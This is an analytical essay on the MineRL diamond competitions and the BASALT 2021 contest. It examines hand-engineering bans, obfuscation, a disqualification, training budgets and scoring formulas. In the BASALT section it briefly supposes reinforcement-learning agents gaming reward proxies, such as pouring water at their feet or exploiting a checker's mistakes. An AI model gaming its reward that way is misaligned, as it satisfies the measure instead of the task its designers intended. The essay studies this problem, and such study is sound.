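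In *Division of datasets based on reward*, a forum thread started by michael-tanaka, an entrant asked whether this was legal. Houghton answered for the organizers that agents could learn from the reward, but that switching policies at hand-encoded reward thresholds sounded like a hard-coded controller. Houghton suggested training a controller that saw only the reward and chose among a fixed number of policies. The entrant then asked whether splitting the *demonstrations* with if-then rules on accumulated reward was also forbidden, but nobody replied.

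That unanswered question matters because a person can put a condition into the training data instead of the agent. HelloWorld's entry, SEIHAI, is an example. It had five agents, for chopping trees, crafting a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, crafting stone tools and searching for iron. Mao and colleagues note that switching agents after the first log would fail, since the wooden pickaxe needs at least three, and that switching on reward would break the rules anyway. So they cut each human recording into five parts, using the smallest numbers of logs and stones needed for the later tools, and labelled every frame with its part. They then trained a network, the scheduler, to predict the label from the current state.

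If the scheduler learned its labels perfectly, SEIHAI would behave exactly like an agent with the banned if-statements. Mao and colleagues report that their program derived the minimum number of logs from the demonstrations and that the organizers permitted this, much as they had accepted the sub-goals of the 2019 winner. The numbers are learned, but people who knew the recipes decided to have five stages and to divide them by logs and stones.

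The team also used its knowledge of the game to make choices within the stages. For tree chopping, digging and searching, it sorted the demonstrators' actions by whether the inventory vector changed afterwards, then clustered each group into 30 actions. The two crafting agents had only the actions that changed the inventory. The agent for the wooden pickaxe did not use the image, because crafting depends on what the player is carrying. The agent for stone tools had no trained policy and picked at random from its short list of crafting actions until the tools appeared.

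The official evaluation ran SEIHAI for 200 episodes.

| How far SEIHAI got | Episodes |
|---|---|
| No log at all | 72 |
| Wooden pickaxe or further | 92 |
| Stone or further | 72 |
| Both a stone pickaxe and a furnace | 61 |
| Iron ore | 14 |
| Iron ingot | 0 |

By these counts, the random crafting stage earned about 20 points per episode, half of SEIHAI's score of 39.55. A stone pickaxe and a furnace earn 32 points each, so the 61 episodes with both and the two with only one of them add up to 3,968 points. The stage could only earn those points because the earlier agents had delivered stone, although the program did find the crafting actions by itself. Random choice works here for the same reason that fixed crafting sequences worked in 2019, which is that trying to craft without the materials does nothing. The 20 points are therefore very weak evidence about imitation learning or reinforcement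 learning.

Unlike SEIHAI, the entry from michal_opanowicz had no stages. One network with a memory of earlier frames learned to predict which of 120 action clusters the human would choose next. It never trained in the game, and it scored 13.29, the best result in the demonstrations-only track. That is only a third of SEIHAI's score, but it is much easier to credit to a learning method.

### The picture on the screen

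The organizers also left the images that the agent sees unscrambled. An entrant could still write a detector for brown, trunk-shaped regions, and the only obstacles were the rules and the new textures in Round 2. Guss and colleagues list this as a limitation, but defend it because learning from pixels is an important open problem. Scrambling the images would also have made existing computer vision methods much harder to use.

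Some entrants used the image in ways that needed no hand-written description of a tree. MichalOp's *MineRL2020*, the code release for the michal_opanowicz entry, lists shuffling the colour channels of the training images among its methods, which should make a network less dependent on particular colours. The team cit-ec.de, from Bielefeld University, tried to learn which objects mattered, using a method described in *Critic Guided Segmentation of Rewarding Objects in First-Person Views* (2021). One network, the critic, learns from the demonstrations to predict how much reward will follow a given image. A second network marks a region of the image, and is trained so that cutting that region out of a promising image lowers the critic's prediction and pasting it into an unpromising image raises it. Without any labels, the second network learned to pick out tree trunks.

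That is a good example of what the organizers hoped for, since the same procedure could find rewarding objects in other games. The organizers later threw out the score of the team that published this method.

### "Completely prevented"

In their report on the 2020 competition, Guss and colleagues write that obfuscation "completely prevented" action shaping and feature engineering. They list cit-ec.de as the winner, with 72.51 points. A year later, Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) wrote in a footnote to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the organizers had retroactively disqualified the original first-placed team of 2020, which had scored over 70, for breaking the rules. Only cit-ec.de had scored that high. Kanervisto and colleagues' revised ranking puts HelloWorld first with 39.55 points, and Mao and colleagues' results table omits cit-ec.de.

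Neither competition report names the rule that cit-ec.de broke. Besides hand engineering, the rules covered outside data, pretrained networks and the number of frames an agent could practise on. If cit-ec.de had specified actions or features by hand, then obfuscation failed to prevent hand engineering in the highest-scoring entry. A breach of the data rules would not be evidence about whether obfuscation works. In either case, retraining and obfuscation together let a rule-breaking entry reach first place, and the organizers discovered this only after they had published the result.

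The timing of the code review may partly explain this. AIcrowd's rules scheduled an inspection of the leading teams' code for the end of Round 1. In that round, cit-ec.de competed in the demonstrations-only track and scored 6.40. It moved to the main track for Round 2, so the inspection could not have covered the program that scored 72.51.

Even without the disqualification, "completely prevented" is an overstatement. SEIHAI's designers decided by hand to give its crafting agents only inventory-changing actions, which is action shaping, and to have one of them ignore the image, which is a choice of features. Rabbits likewise gave only the inventory vector to the network that recognised its ten stages. Obfuscation did prevent entrants from naming a particular action or item in code, or at least made it very awkward. Nobody could write "craft planks" or count logs in a readable inventory, and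 a vector copied from Round 1 stopped working in Round 2. Entrants responded by writing programs that found the relevant actions and quantities in the demonstrations. This is progress over 2019, since such programs have to get something from the data, but their scores still depended on what the entrants knew about Minecraft.

Guss and colleagues propose a stronger test, which is to train each submission on a second game encoded into vectors of the same length. Plain behavioural cloning on k-means clusters would at least run on that game, but SEIHAI's agent for stone tools would be useless in a game without them.

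### Why the fall in scores is hard to read

Scores were much lower in 2020 than in 2019. Guss and colleagues compare the averages of the top nine teams. The last column below shows the 2020 figures recalculated without cit-ec.de, which moves each of the remaining teams up a place.

| Top-nine average | 2019 | 2020 as first published | 2020 without cit-ec.de |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 31.77 | 8.13 | about 7.8 |
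| Round 2 | 25.84 | 16.42 | 8.36 |

Only seven teams scored above zero in Round 2, so the published nine-team average of 16.42 includes two zeros. The disqualified team supplied almost half of the total. The other eight scores average 9.4, or 8.36 if a third zero replaces the disqualified score. The apparent doubling of the average between the two rounds of 2020 therefore comes almost entirely from that team.

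Differences between neighbouring teams mean even less. The final ranking used each team's best submission, but another HelloWorld entry on AIcrowd's list scored 18.22, less than half of the team's best. Two other entries from michal_opanowicz scored 10.08 and 3.90. The code may have changed between submissions, but MichalOp's notes give a range of about 11 to 16 for the finished agent. The third-place score was 13.29 and the fourth-place score was 12.79, so another training run could easily have reversed them.

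The drop from 25.84 to 8.36 isn't a clean measure of how much hand engineering contributed in 2019, because several other things changed at the same time. The organizers cut training from six days to four. They also banned bundled actions outright, so the effect of the written rule can't be separated from the effect of the obfuscation. Different people entered, and although the number of teams rose from 47 to 95, they made fewer submissions, which Guss and colleagues attribute partly to the pandemic. Some teams put their effort into the new demonstrations-only track. One change helped the entrants, since the organizers had released the code of the top 2019 teams.

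The most serious confound is that obfuscation hurts learning methods too. An agent that never used a script still has to learn from unlabelled vectors, and if it relies on clustering, it may lose the ability to look upward. Scores fell partly because entrants could no longer use hand engineering and partly because obfuscated data is harder to learn from. Measuring each effect would require running the same learning program, with the same training time, on both the readable and obfuscated versions of the game.

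## MineRL 2021: the same task with and without a ban on hand engineering

In 2021, the MineRL organizers ran the diamond task in two tracks. The research track kept the 2020 rules. In the new intro track, entrants could use any method, including scripts, as long as they did not directly modify the game. The best intro entry scored 645.55, and the best research entry scored 76.97. Part of that difference comes from hand engineering, but the tracks also differed in how much training they allowed and what the agents could read.

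### The two sets of rules

| | Intro track | Research track |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts, hand-picked actions, shaped rewards | Allowed | Banned |
| Inventory and actions | Readable | Unlabelled vectors |
| Training | Any amount, on any hardware | 8 million frames, four days on one GPU |
| Final submission | A finished agent | Training code, which the organizers ran |

Both tracks had the same task and milestone points, and both tested agents in unseen worlds. For the intro track, the organizers provided a sample agent that followed a fixed sequence of actions, plus two that combined scripts with learning. Kanervisto and colleagues report that in the research track, the organizers now checked the leading teams' code in both rounds. A team could no longer avoid inspection by switching tracks halfway, as the disqualified team of 2020 had.

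The top three intro entries averaged 479.3 points, while the top three in Round 1 of the research track averaged 48.5. Retraining can't explain this gap, because research teams also submitted finished agents in Round 1.

Six teams reached the published top ten of both tracks.

| Team | Intro | Research, Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 |
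| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 |

Every team did better in the intro track, but the rankings were very different. WinOrGoHome won the intro track and came last of the six in the research round, while PA-P went from last to second. The rank correlation is about −0.4. With only six teams, that is compatible with no relation between the rankings, and some teams may have put most of their effort into one track. Still, the intro leaderboard was a poor guide to which team had the best general learning method.

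### X3: scripts against learned stages

X3's intro agent was mostly a behaviour tree, a hand-written controller that checks conditions in a fixed order to choose a behaviour. The team also wrote compound actions, such as attacking until the inventory changes or a timer runs out, and clearing a nearby vein of ore. A hand-set colour filter recognized certain blocks and helped the agent avoid death. The agent learned only the tree-chopping stage, using soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), a reinforcement learning method that gives demonstrated actions a constant reward.

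Kanervisto and colleagues write that this agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and found a diamond in 10%. Those rates would give at least 485 points, more than the official score of 442.38, so they probably come from a different set of runs.

For the research track, X3 had to learn the later stages too. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent, which won with 76.97 points. A program divided the human recordings into stages based on the timing of rewards. It made each milestone that took players a long time its own stage and merged neighbouring milestones that players reached in quick succession, which gave seven stages. A controller network then learned to predict the current stage from the obfuscated inventory vector.

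SEIHAI, the 2020 winner, split its recordings by the number of logs and stones needed for tools. JueWu-MC's rule about delays depends less on Minecraft's recipes and could be used in any game with milestone rewards. The table gives the share of attempts at each stage that succeeded.

| Stage | JueWu-MC's method | JueWu-MC | SEIHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logs | SQIL with a shaped reward | 92% | 64% |
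| 2. Wooden pickaxe | Majority vote of ten cloned policies | 96% | 78.6% |
| 3. Stone | Pretraining on demonstrations, no practice | 96% | 78.3% |
| 4. Furnace | Random choice among three action clusters | 87% | 84.7% |
| 5. Iron ore | Reinforcement learning | 46% | 23% |
| 6. Iron pickaxe | Random choice among three action clusters | 11% | 0% |
| 7. Diamond | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% |

X3 used SQIL to chop trees in both tracks. In the research track it worked 92% of the time, so a perfect success rate would have raised the research score by less than a tenth. Almost all of the 365-point gap between X3's two agents must therefore come from the later stages, which the team scripted in one track and had to learn or search for in the other.

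This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the 2021 results, though it is imperfect because the scripts also relied on readable inputs. The scripted stages needed no training frames, and X3's research-track tree-chopper learned within the sample cap. An agent combining that tree-chopper with X3's intro-track scripts would probably have scored far above 76.97.

### What JueWu-MC's score says about its method

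JueWu-MC introduced several learning techniques that don't rely on Minecraft recipes. One helps the agent decide where to look. For each action, a network learns to predict the next image from the current one, and a second network learns a mask over the parts of the image that matter for that prediction. The policy then gives those parts extra weight. For the attack action, the mask highlighted the object in front of the agent without any object labels.

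Another technique helps the agent repeat its own successes. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell states in successful attempts from states in failed ones, and the agent receives an extra reward for arriving in a new state $s'$:

$$\bar{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } D(s') > 1-\epsilon \\ -1 & \text{if } D(s') < \epsilon \end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent gets a bonus only where the discriminator assigns success a probability of at least 90%. This should lead the agent back towards promising states after a mistake.

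For crafting, the program found the most common sequence of actions in the demonstrations, discarded recordings that didn't follow it, and trained ten policies on different subsets of the rest. This replaces a hand-written crafting script with one extracted from data.

Lin and colleagues removed the mask, the discriminator and the crafting method one at a time, and the score fell each time. Removing the discriminator lowered the score least, which makes sense because it mainly helps at the iron ore stage, which many episodes never reach. These ablations are much better evidence for the method than first place on the leaderboard.

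Some of the score still depends on choices that fit this task unusually well. In stages 4 and 6 the agent crafts at random, as SEIHAI's agent for stone tools did. In stage 1, Lin and colleagues also used "explicitly guided reward shaping", which increased the agent's reward as it approached rewarding states. The rules banned reward shaping, but the organizers accepted the entry, perhaps because the program worked out the rewarding states from data, without any reference to trees.

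The official score was also lower than the team's own evaluation scores, which exceeded 100 points. Lin and colleagues blame a change in the version of MineRL that the competition server used.

### WinOrGoHome: reinforcement learning with a lot of help

Surprisingly, the winning agent in the Intro track relied more on learning than X3's did. WinOrGoHome trained it as a single policy by reinforcement learning, with no hand-written controller and no division into stages. The team designed the 20 actions the policy could choose from, and used its knowledge of Minecraft to block some of them when they seemed likely to be useless. It also rewrote the reward to guide the agent through the dependencies between items, and gave the policy a running total of everything the agent had collected.

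This agent found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. These and X3's were the first diamonds found in a MineRL competition. Diamonds account for about 215 of the agent's 645.55 points. It earned the other 430 from the items up to the iron pickaxe, which is 79% of the 547 points available for them, so it was also very reliable in the earlier stages.

Training took about 2.5 billion frames, including the three in every four that the agent skipped. That is roughly 310 times the research track's cap and equivalent to about four years of continuous play. One copy of MineRL runs at 300 frames per second at most, so it would need about 96 days to produce that many frames.

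WinOrGoHome's research agent had almost nothing in common with this one and learned only from demonstrations, using the action clusters and behavioural cloning of the 2020 team NoActionWasted. The team added the current reward to the agent's inputs so that it could distinguish stages, and gave more weight to demonstrated moments when the inventory vector changed a lot. These improvements raised the score from NoActionWasted's 12.79 to 22.97 in Round 2, enough for second place.

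The 623-point gap between WinOrGoHome's two agents therefore can't be attributed to any one cause. The intro agent had hand-designed actions, a rewritten reward, readable inputs and a different learning algorithm. It also trained in the game for 2.5 billion frames, while the research agent never trained in the game. Two runs that the competition didn't include would help separate these causes. Running the intro program for only 8 million frames would show how much the long training mattered. Running it for the full 2.5 billion frames with ordinary actions and the standard milestone reward would show how much the hand-designed parts mattered.

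### One if-then statement

Kanervisto and colleagues use the wooden pickaxe to show why scripting is useful. An agent has to craft a table, place it, look at it and choose the action that makes the pickaxe. This happens once per episode, so a learner sees very few examples, and each depends on several earlier steps going right. A programmer can script the final crafting step with one if-then statement that checks whether the agent has the materials.

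The item-by-item results fit this explanation. The research agents' success rates dropped sharply at the wooden pickaxe, while the best intro agent's did not. Finding a tree and walking up to it is much harder to write as rules than crafting a pickaxe, and the two leading intro teams both used learning for it. The organizers also blame the sample cap and the game's slowness, which makes algorithms hard to tune.

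### Did the open track bring people in?

The organizers had added the intro track partly because they thought that the difficulty of the 2020 rules discouraged newcomers.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 47 | 95 | 59 |
| Individuals | 1,115 | 707 | 468 |
| Submissions | 662 | 490 | 1,190 |
| Submissions scoring above zero before the final round | 38 | 36 | 55 |
| Of these, in the research track | 38 | 36 | 36 |

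Fewer people signed up in 2021 than in 2020, but they submitted more than twice as many entries. The number of research entries that scored above zero stayed at 36, so the new intro track added activity without visibly drawing any away from the harder research track. The organizers closed the intro track a few weeks early to encourage newcomers to move on to the research track, but there was no visible sign that they did.

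Besides adding the intro track, the organizers offered notebooks that ran in a web browser, a workshop and more help for beginners. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend that other competitions add an open track, but keep the restricted track and give it the larger prizes. The open track also helps readers interpret the research scores, because it shows how far engineering can get on the same task.

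### Dreamer: simplifying the game for every algorithm

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known later result on the diamond task. Its agent, Dreamer, was the first to collect diamonds from scratch without human demonstrations or a hand-built curriculum of easier tasks. Dreamer learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each possible action. It then trains on these predictions, using a second network to estimate how good each outcome is and a third to learn which actions lead to the best ones. Training took 100 million frames and nine days on one GPU.

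Dreamer's designers built their environment on MineRL but changed it considerably.

| Setting | MineRL research track, 2021 | Dreamer's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Blocks break within a few frames |
| Actions | Vectors of 64 numbers | 25 fixed actions, including crafting |
| Inventory | Unlabelled vector | Readable counts, plus the highest count so far |
| Reward | 1 to 1,024 points per milestone | 1 point per milestone, with small changes for health |
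| Episode length | 18,000 frames | 36,000 frames |
| Training limit | 8 million frames | 100 million frames |

They also held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds because the game sometimes didn't register a quick press. They let an episode continue after the agent broke diamond ore so that it had time to pick up the diamond.

The change to block-breaking matters most because it removes the obstacle that CraftRL got around in 2019 with its bundled attacks. At normal speed, an untrained policy that picks among 25 actions at random would attack for 400 frames in a row with probability $(1/25)^{400}$, or about $10^{-560}$. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge, which seems right. But "from scratch" then means learning in a game where people have already removed one of the worst exploration problems.

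This objection doesn't undermine the comparison between algorithms, because the designers changed the game for every algorithm they tested. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives average returns of 9.1 for Dreamer, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, where each of the twelve milestones is worth one point. All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond during training, and none of the other agents did. Dreamer also used the same settings on more than 150 other tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. These results are direct evidence that the method works beyond Minecraft, and the MineRL leaderboards never provided such evidence for their entries.

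Dreamer is much better evidence for a learning method than WinOrGoHome's agent, even though it was worse at finding diamonds. At the end of training, Dreamer obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, while WinOrGoHome's agent had managed 21% in episodes half as long, with 25 times as much training.

### Progress since Dreamer

Newer agents have dropped some of Dreamer's simplifications. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), sees only the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, so it has to craft by clicking through the game's menus. It learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time.

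Dreamer 4 learned 20 separate tasks, and during evaluation a fixed sequence of prompts, supplied by a person, still guided it through the intermediate ones towards diamonds. This is a small amount of hand engineering, much like the stages in a state machine. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also tested a version that had the same world model and prompts but only copied human actions. The agent that practised inside the world model did better than this version, with larger gains at the harder milestones. The prompts can't explain that improvement, although they may explain part of the overall success rate.

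*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares an agent called Mirror with the older Dreamer after about 10 million frames, close to MineRL's old cap. Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes, against 1.7% for Dreamer. Mirror's figure represents only 11 successes in 128 episodes, but the result is more impressive because Dreamer had the advantage of easier crafting actions, faster block-breaking and task rewards.

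Researchers still use the original 15-minute task. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) keeps the milestone rewards and the requirement to train from scratch, but gives its agent a readable inventory and named crafting actions. The obfuscation used in 2020 and 2021 has not become part of the standard task.

Language-model agents now get diamonds far more often than any of these, but with much more help from their tools. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents writing their own programs had diamonds within two hours. The software library they used let them identify blocks behind solid rock.

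In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information helps by running the same agents in the same worlds with and without it. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76–94% of hour-long runs when their tools could read hidden blocks, and in 32–40% when the tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched. When the tools can read hidden blocks, a hand-written routine locates the ore, a stage at which JueWu-MC's learned policy had a success rate of zero.

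## BASALT 2021: tasks without a formal success test, and almost no rules on method

In the diamond contests, the game recorded each agent's progress. BASALT, which ran alongside the 2021 diamond contest, had four tasks with no reward function, and entrants could build their agents in almost any way, including with scripts. KAIROS, the winning team, relied heavily on scripts, although the organizers had expected hand-written solutions to fail on these tasks even without a ban. The team's lead came entirely from one task.

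### Four tasks described in English

Each task was a short English description and a Minecraft environment. The last column below gives the average length of later human recordings of the same tasks, from *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | Where the agent starts | What it has to do | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | Explore until it finds a natural cave | 60 s |
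| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills, with two buckets of water | Make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 84 s |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village, with fences and animal food | Build a pen beside a house and get a pair of animals into it | 119 s |
| BuildVillageHouse | A village, with building materials | Build a house in the local style without damaging the village | 391 s |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent takes its picture by throwing a snowball, and whatever it is looking at when it throws counts as the photograph. The agent also ends the other three tasks by throwing a snowball.

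The organizers chose these tasks because they expected it would be hard to write reward functions for them. Raters judged a waterfall partly on how pleasing the picture was, and nobody has a formula for that. Simple substitutes go wrong easily. For example, an agent rewarded for emptying a bucket would learn to pour water at its feet.

The rules made it even harder to write a reward. Entrants couldn't read the game's internal state, even during training, so a reward for being in a village would have needed a program that recognizes villages in images.

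### Hard to check is not the same as hard to script

A task that is hard to write a checker for can still be easy to script. Let $G_w$ be the set of attempts that a sensible judge would accept in world $w$. A checker has to decide whether $\tau \in G_w$ for any attempt $\tau$, including very strange ones, because an agent trained on the checker's verdicts will tend to find its mistakes. A script only has to produce one member of $G_w$ in most worlds. The programmer can pick a way of making waterfalls that usually looks fine without defining what makes a waterfall beautiful.

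The four tasks differ a lot on these two measures. The table gives rough judgments, and its middle column assumes a checker that can read the game's full state.

| Task | Writing a checker | Writing a script |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Fairly easy, apart from borderline cases such as overhangs | Wandering is easy, but stopping in the right place requires recognizing a cave |
| Waterfall | Easy for the water, very hard for the beauty | Easy once the agent is on high ground |
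| Pen | Fairly easy: count the animals inside a closed fence | Fencing flat ground is easy, but luring animals is hard |
| House | Very hard, because of the style | Feasible on flat ground, with one fixed design for each type of village |

So the waterfall and the house are hard to check but fairly easy to script, while the pen is easier to check and harder to script. The organizers' argument about reward functions is therefore strongest for the waterfall and the house, the two tasks that scripts are most likely to solve.

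Some evidence from the KAIROS team supports this. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022), a version of the team's agent with hand-written movement clearly beat behavioural cloning on the waterfall and house tasks, but was only slightly ahead on the pen task and level on the cave task.

A script may still satisfy only the part of a task that is easy to check. Milani and colleagues asked raters separate questions about facts, such as whether the agent created a waterfall, and about quality, such as whether it chose a good location. The partly scripted winner of the 2022 contest made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but did much worse than people at choosing a location and taking the photograph. Such a script can still win a head-to-head match if the other agent makes no waterfall.

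### Why the organizers allowed almost everything

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues call the rules "no-holds-barred". They argue that the real world places no restrictions on how people build AI systems, so a contest meant to resemble it shouldn't either. They did ban extracting extra information from the simulator, because real life has no equivalent. For example, a robot in a forest can't look up its exact distance from the nearest tree.

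The competition also limited training for all four tasks together to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, according to AIcrowd's competition page. The organizers planned to delete files over 30 MB before retraining, to keep out pretrained models and large datasets. But they encouraged entrants to collect additional human feedback, and according to a forum answer in *Is it allowed to access provided demonstrations during inference?*, agents could consult the human recordings during the test.

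Open rules saved the organizers a lot of work. Any way of doing the task counted as progress, so they received barely any questions about what was legal, whereas the ban on domain knowledge had led to a great many in 2019.

The argument from the real world supports the agent claim, that an entry does the task. But the organizers also wanted to promote learning from human feedback, which requires the method claim. An open contest can support both claims only if scripts do badly at its tasks.

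The organizers knew they were taking this risk. While choosing the tasks, they considered how entrants might use handcrafted rewards and rules, and dropped a couple of candidates that looked vulnerable to this. They predicted that writing good enough rules for the remaining tasks would take more work than building a system that learns from demonstrations.

Critics objected at the launch that the tasks might be simple enough to solve with hand-written rules that would be useless on harder tasks, such as following arbitrary instructions. The organizers replied that people who deploy AI systems do know the task in advance, so a realistic contest shouldn't ban strategies that depend on knowing it. That is a good reply if someone cares about the task itself. But the contest's purpose, according to the proposal, is to find algorithms that will eventually transfer to hard-to-specify real-world problems,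 and a script for making waterfalls won't transfer to any of them.

### Would four tasks discourage scripts?

The organizers tried to discourage task-specific code mainly by scoring all four tasks together. Entrants could use different training code for each task, but the organizers hoped a combined score would make general methods more attractive.

The difficulty is that entrants knew all four tasks from the start and had 100 days to work on them. Suppose a script takes $s$ weeks per task, while a general method takes $L$ weeks to build and another $t$ weeks to adapt to each task. For $N$ tasks, scripting is cheaper when

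$$Ns < L + Nt, \quad\text{or}\quad N < \frac{L}{s-t}$$

If, as an invented example, each script takes two weeks, the general method takes twelve weeks and each adaptation takes half a week, scripting takes less time for up to seven tasks. Four tasks would be too few to discourage it. Scripts for different tasks can also share parts, which lowers $s$. For example, the pen and the house both need flat ground, and the agent ends every task by throwing a snowball.

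Averaging the scores also weakens the incentive to build general methods, because a team can make up for ordinary results on three tasks with an outstanding result on the fourth. A held-out task, which teams learn about only after they submit, would be a much stronger defence against task-specific engineering.

### From human judgments to a final score

The organizers recorded each agent in worlds it had not seen and paid contractors to compare the videos in pairs. The ranking took thousands of these comparisons, most of which gave little information. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on the following year's contest, gives the 2021 draw rate as 80%.

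The organizers computed TrueSkill ratings separately for each task, because an agent that is good at finding caves may be bad at building houses. They then converted each rating $x$ to

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entries' ratings on that task. A team's final score was the average of its four converted ratings.

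The formula in the proposal divided by $\sigma$ alone, which gives every task the same spread. This magnifies chance differences when all the agents perform about equally. If the ratings on a task have a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that is 0.2 above the mean by luck gets a converted rating of 2. With a denominator of at least 1, it gets 0.2.

Unlike the 2019 diamond contest, BASALT scored the agents that teams submitted. The organizers retrained the top entries only to check that the training code produced similar behaviour. Without this check, a team could have trained its agent with far more computing power than allowed, then submitted code that followed the rules but that it had never used. The organizers also read the code and found no reason to disqualify anyone. Scripts were allowed, so retraining would not have exposed them as cheating.

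### One waterfall wins the contest

Shah and colleagues published this leaderboard in their retrospective. The baseline is the behavioural cloning agent the organizers gave every team. The column without the waterfall task is calculated from the published scores.

| Team | Final score | Average without waterfall | Waterfall | House | Pen | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.05 | 2.81 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
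| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.59 | 0.44 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.71 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.17 | −0.29 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.60 |
| UEF | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
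| chrischongtt | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Granite | −0.41 | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.00 | −1.12 | 0.10 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.40 | −0.76 | −0.05 | −0.79 | −0.36 |

The waterfall task contributed 2.81/4, or about 0.70, to KAIROS's average of 0.67, and the other three tasks together lowered the average slightly. On those three, KAIROS averages −0.05, compared with 0.74 for obsidian, 0.69 for NotYourRL and 0.30 for mina. The baseline agent, which every team received, averages −0.14, so the winner barely outscored it outside the waterfall task.

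The other leading teams depended less on their best tasks. Without its cave score, obsidian averages 0.45, and without its pen score, NotYourRL averages 0.20.

KAIROS's first place also depended on the scoring formula. Based on the published scores, dividing by $\sigma$ alone would have put KAIROS fourth, behind obsidian, NotYourRL and mina. Much of that drop comes from the house scores, where the differences are mostly noise, so the organizers had a good reason for the minimum. But even without the house scores, dividing by $\sigma$ alone puts KAIROS third, with 0.86 against 1.16 for obsidian and 1.02 for NotYourRL. The waterfall was the only task where the spread of ratings reached about 1, so the minimum reduced the weight of the other three tasks.

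Neither formula is obviously correct. It depends on whether a huge lead on one task should count for more than solid leads on two.

Even under the official formula, the order of the top three is very uncertain. The retrospective gives the uncertainty of a single TrueSkill rating as about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the uncertainty of an average is about $0.7/\sqrt{4} = 0.35$, and that of the difference between two averages is about 0.5. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06, so the chance that obsidian's agents were really better by this measure is around 45%. Shah and colleagues also say that another round of judging might plausibly reorder the top three.

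However, KAIROS's lead on the waterfall task is much too large to be luck. It beat the next team by 2.60, while the difference between two ratings on a single task has an uncertainty of about 1.

### obsidian: one method for four tasks

obsidian came second with a method called inverse Q-learning, or IQ-Learn, and used no human data apart from the demonstrations. The method trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, although nobody supplies a reward. Both a policy and a reward function follow from $Q$:

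$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$ is the value of being in situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the implied reward is high for what the demonstrators did. Unlike behavioural cloning, which predicts each action separately, this method also takes into account where an action leads. Besides learning from the recordings, obsidian's agents practised in the game.

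The team also gave its policy a memory of earlier frames. Without it, an agent looking at a waterfall can't tell whether it made the waterfall or found it. The agent with memory learned to stay nearby after pouring the water and then end the task, which often determined whether it succeeded.

obsidian used the same approach for all four tasks. It changed the list of actions to include each task's items, the encoding of the inventory, a few settings such as the size of the network, and the length of training. It put in some knowledge by hand, including a confidence threshold that kept agents from ending an episode too early, but this is a small amount compared with a state machine.

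obsidian and NotYourRL were the only entries with above-average scores on every task. For obsidian, this is the best evidence that the 2021 leaderboard offers for a learning method, since the same program had to work four times. It doesn't show how much came from IQ-Learn and how much from memory, because the baseline had neither.

### NotYourRL: a reward model that didn't help

NotYourRL planned to learn a reward model from comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, and to combine it with learning from demonstrations. The team ran short of time, so a program made the comparisons instead of people. It always ranked clips of human play above clips of the agent, and clips of the agent above clips of random play. It also ranked later clips in an episode above earlier ones, because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end.

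The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agents. One likely reason is that the model could predict the labels from cues unrelated to the task. For example, it might have learned that people move the camera smoothly, which doesn't indicate whether a pen has animals in it. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task.

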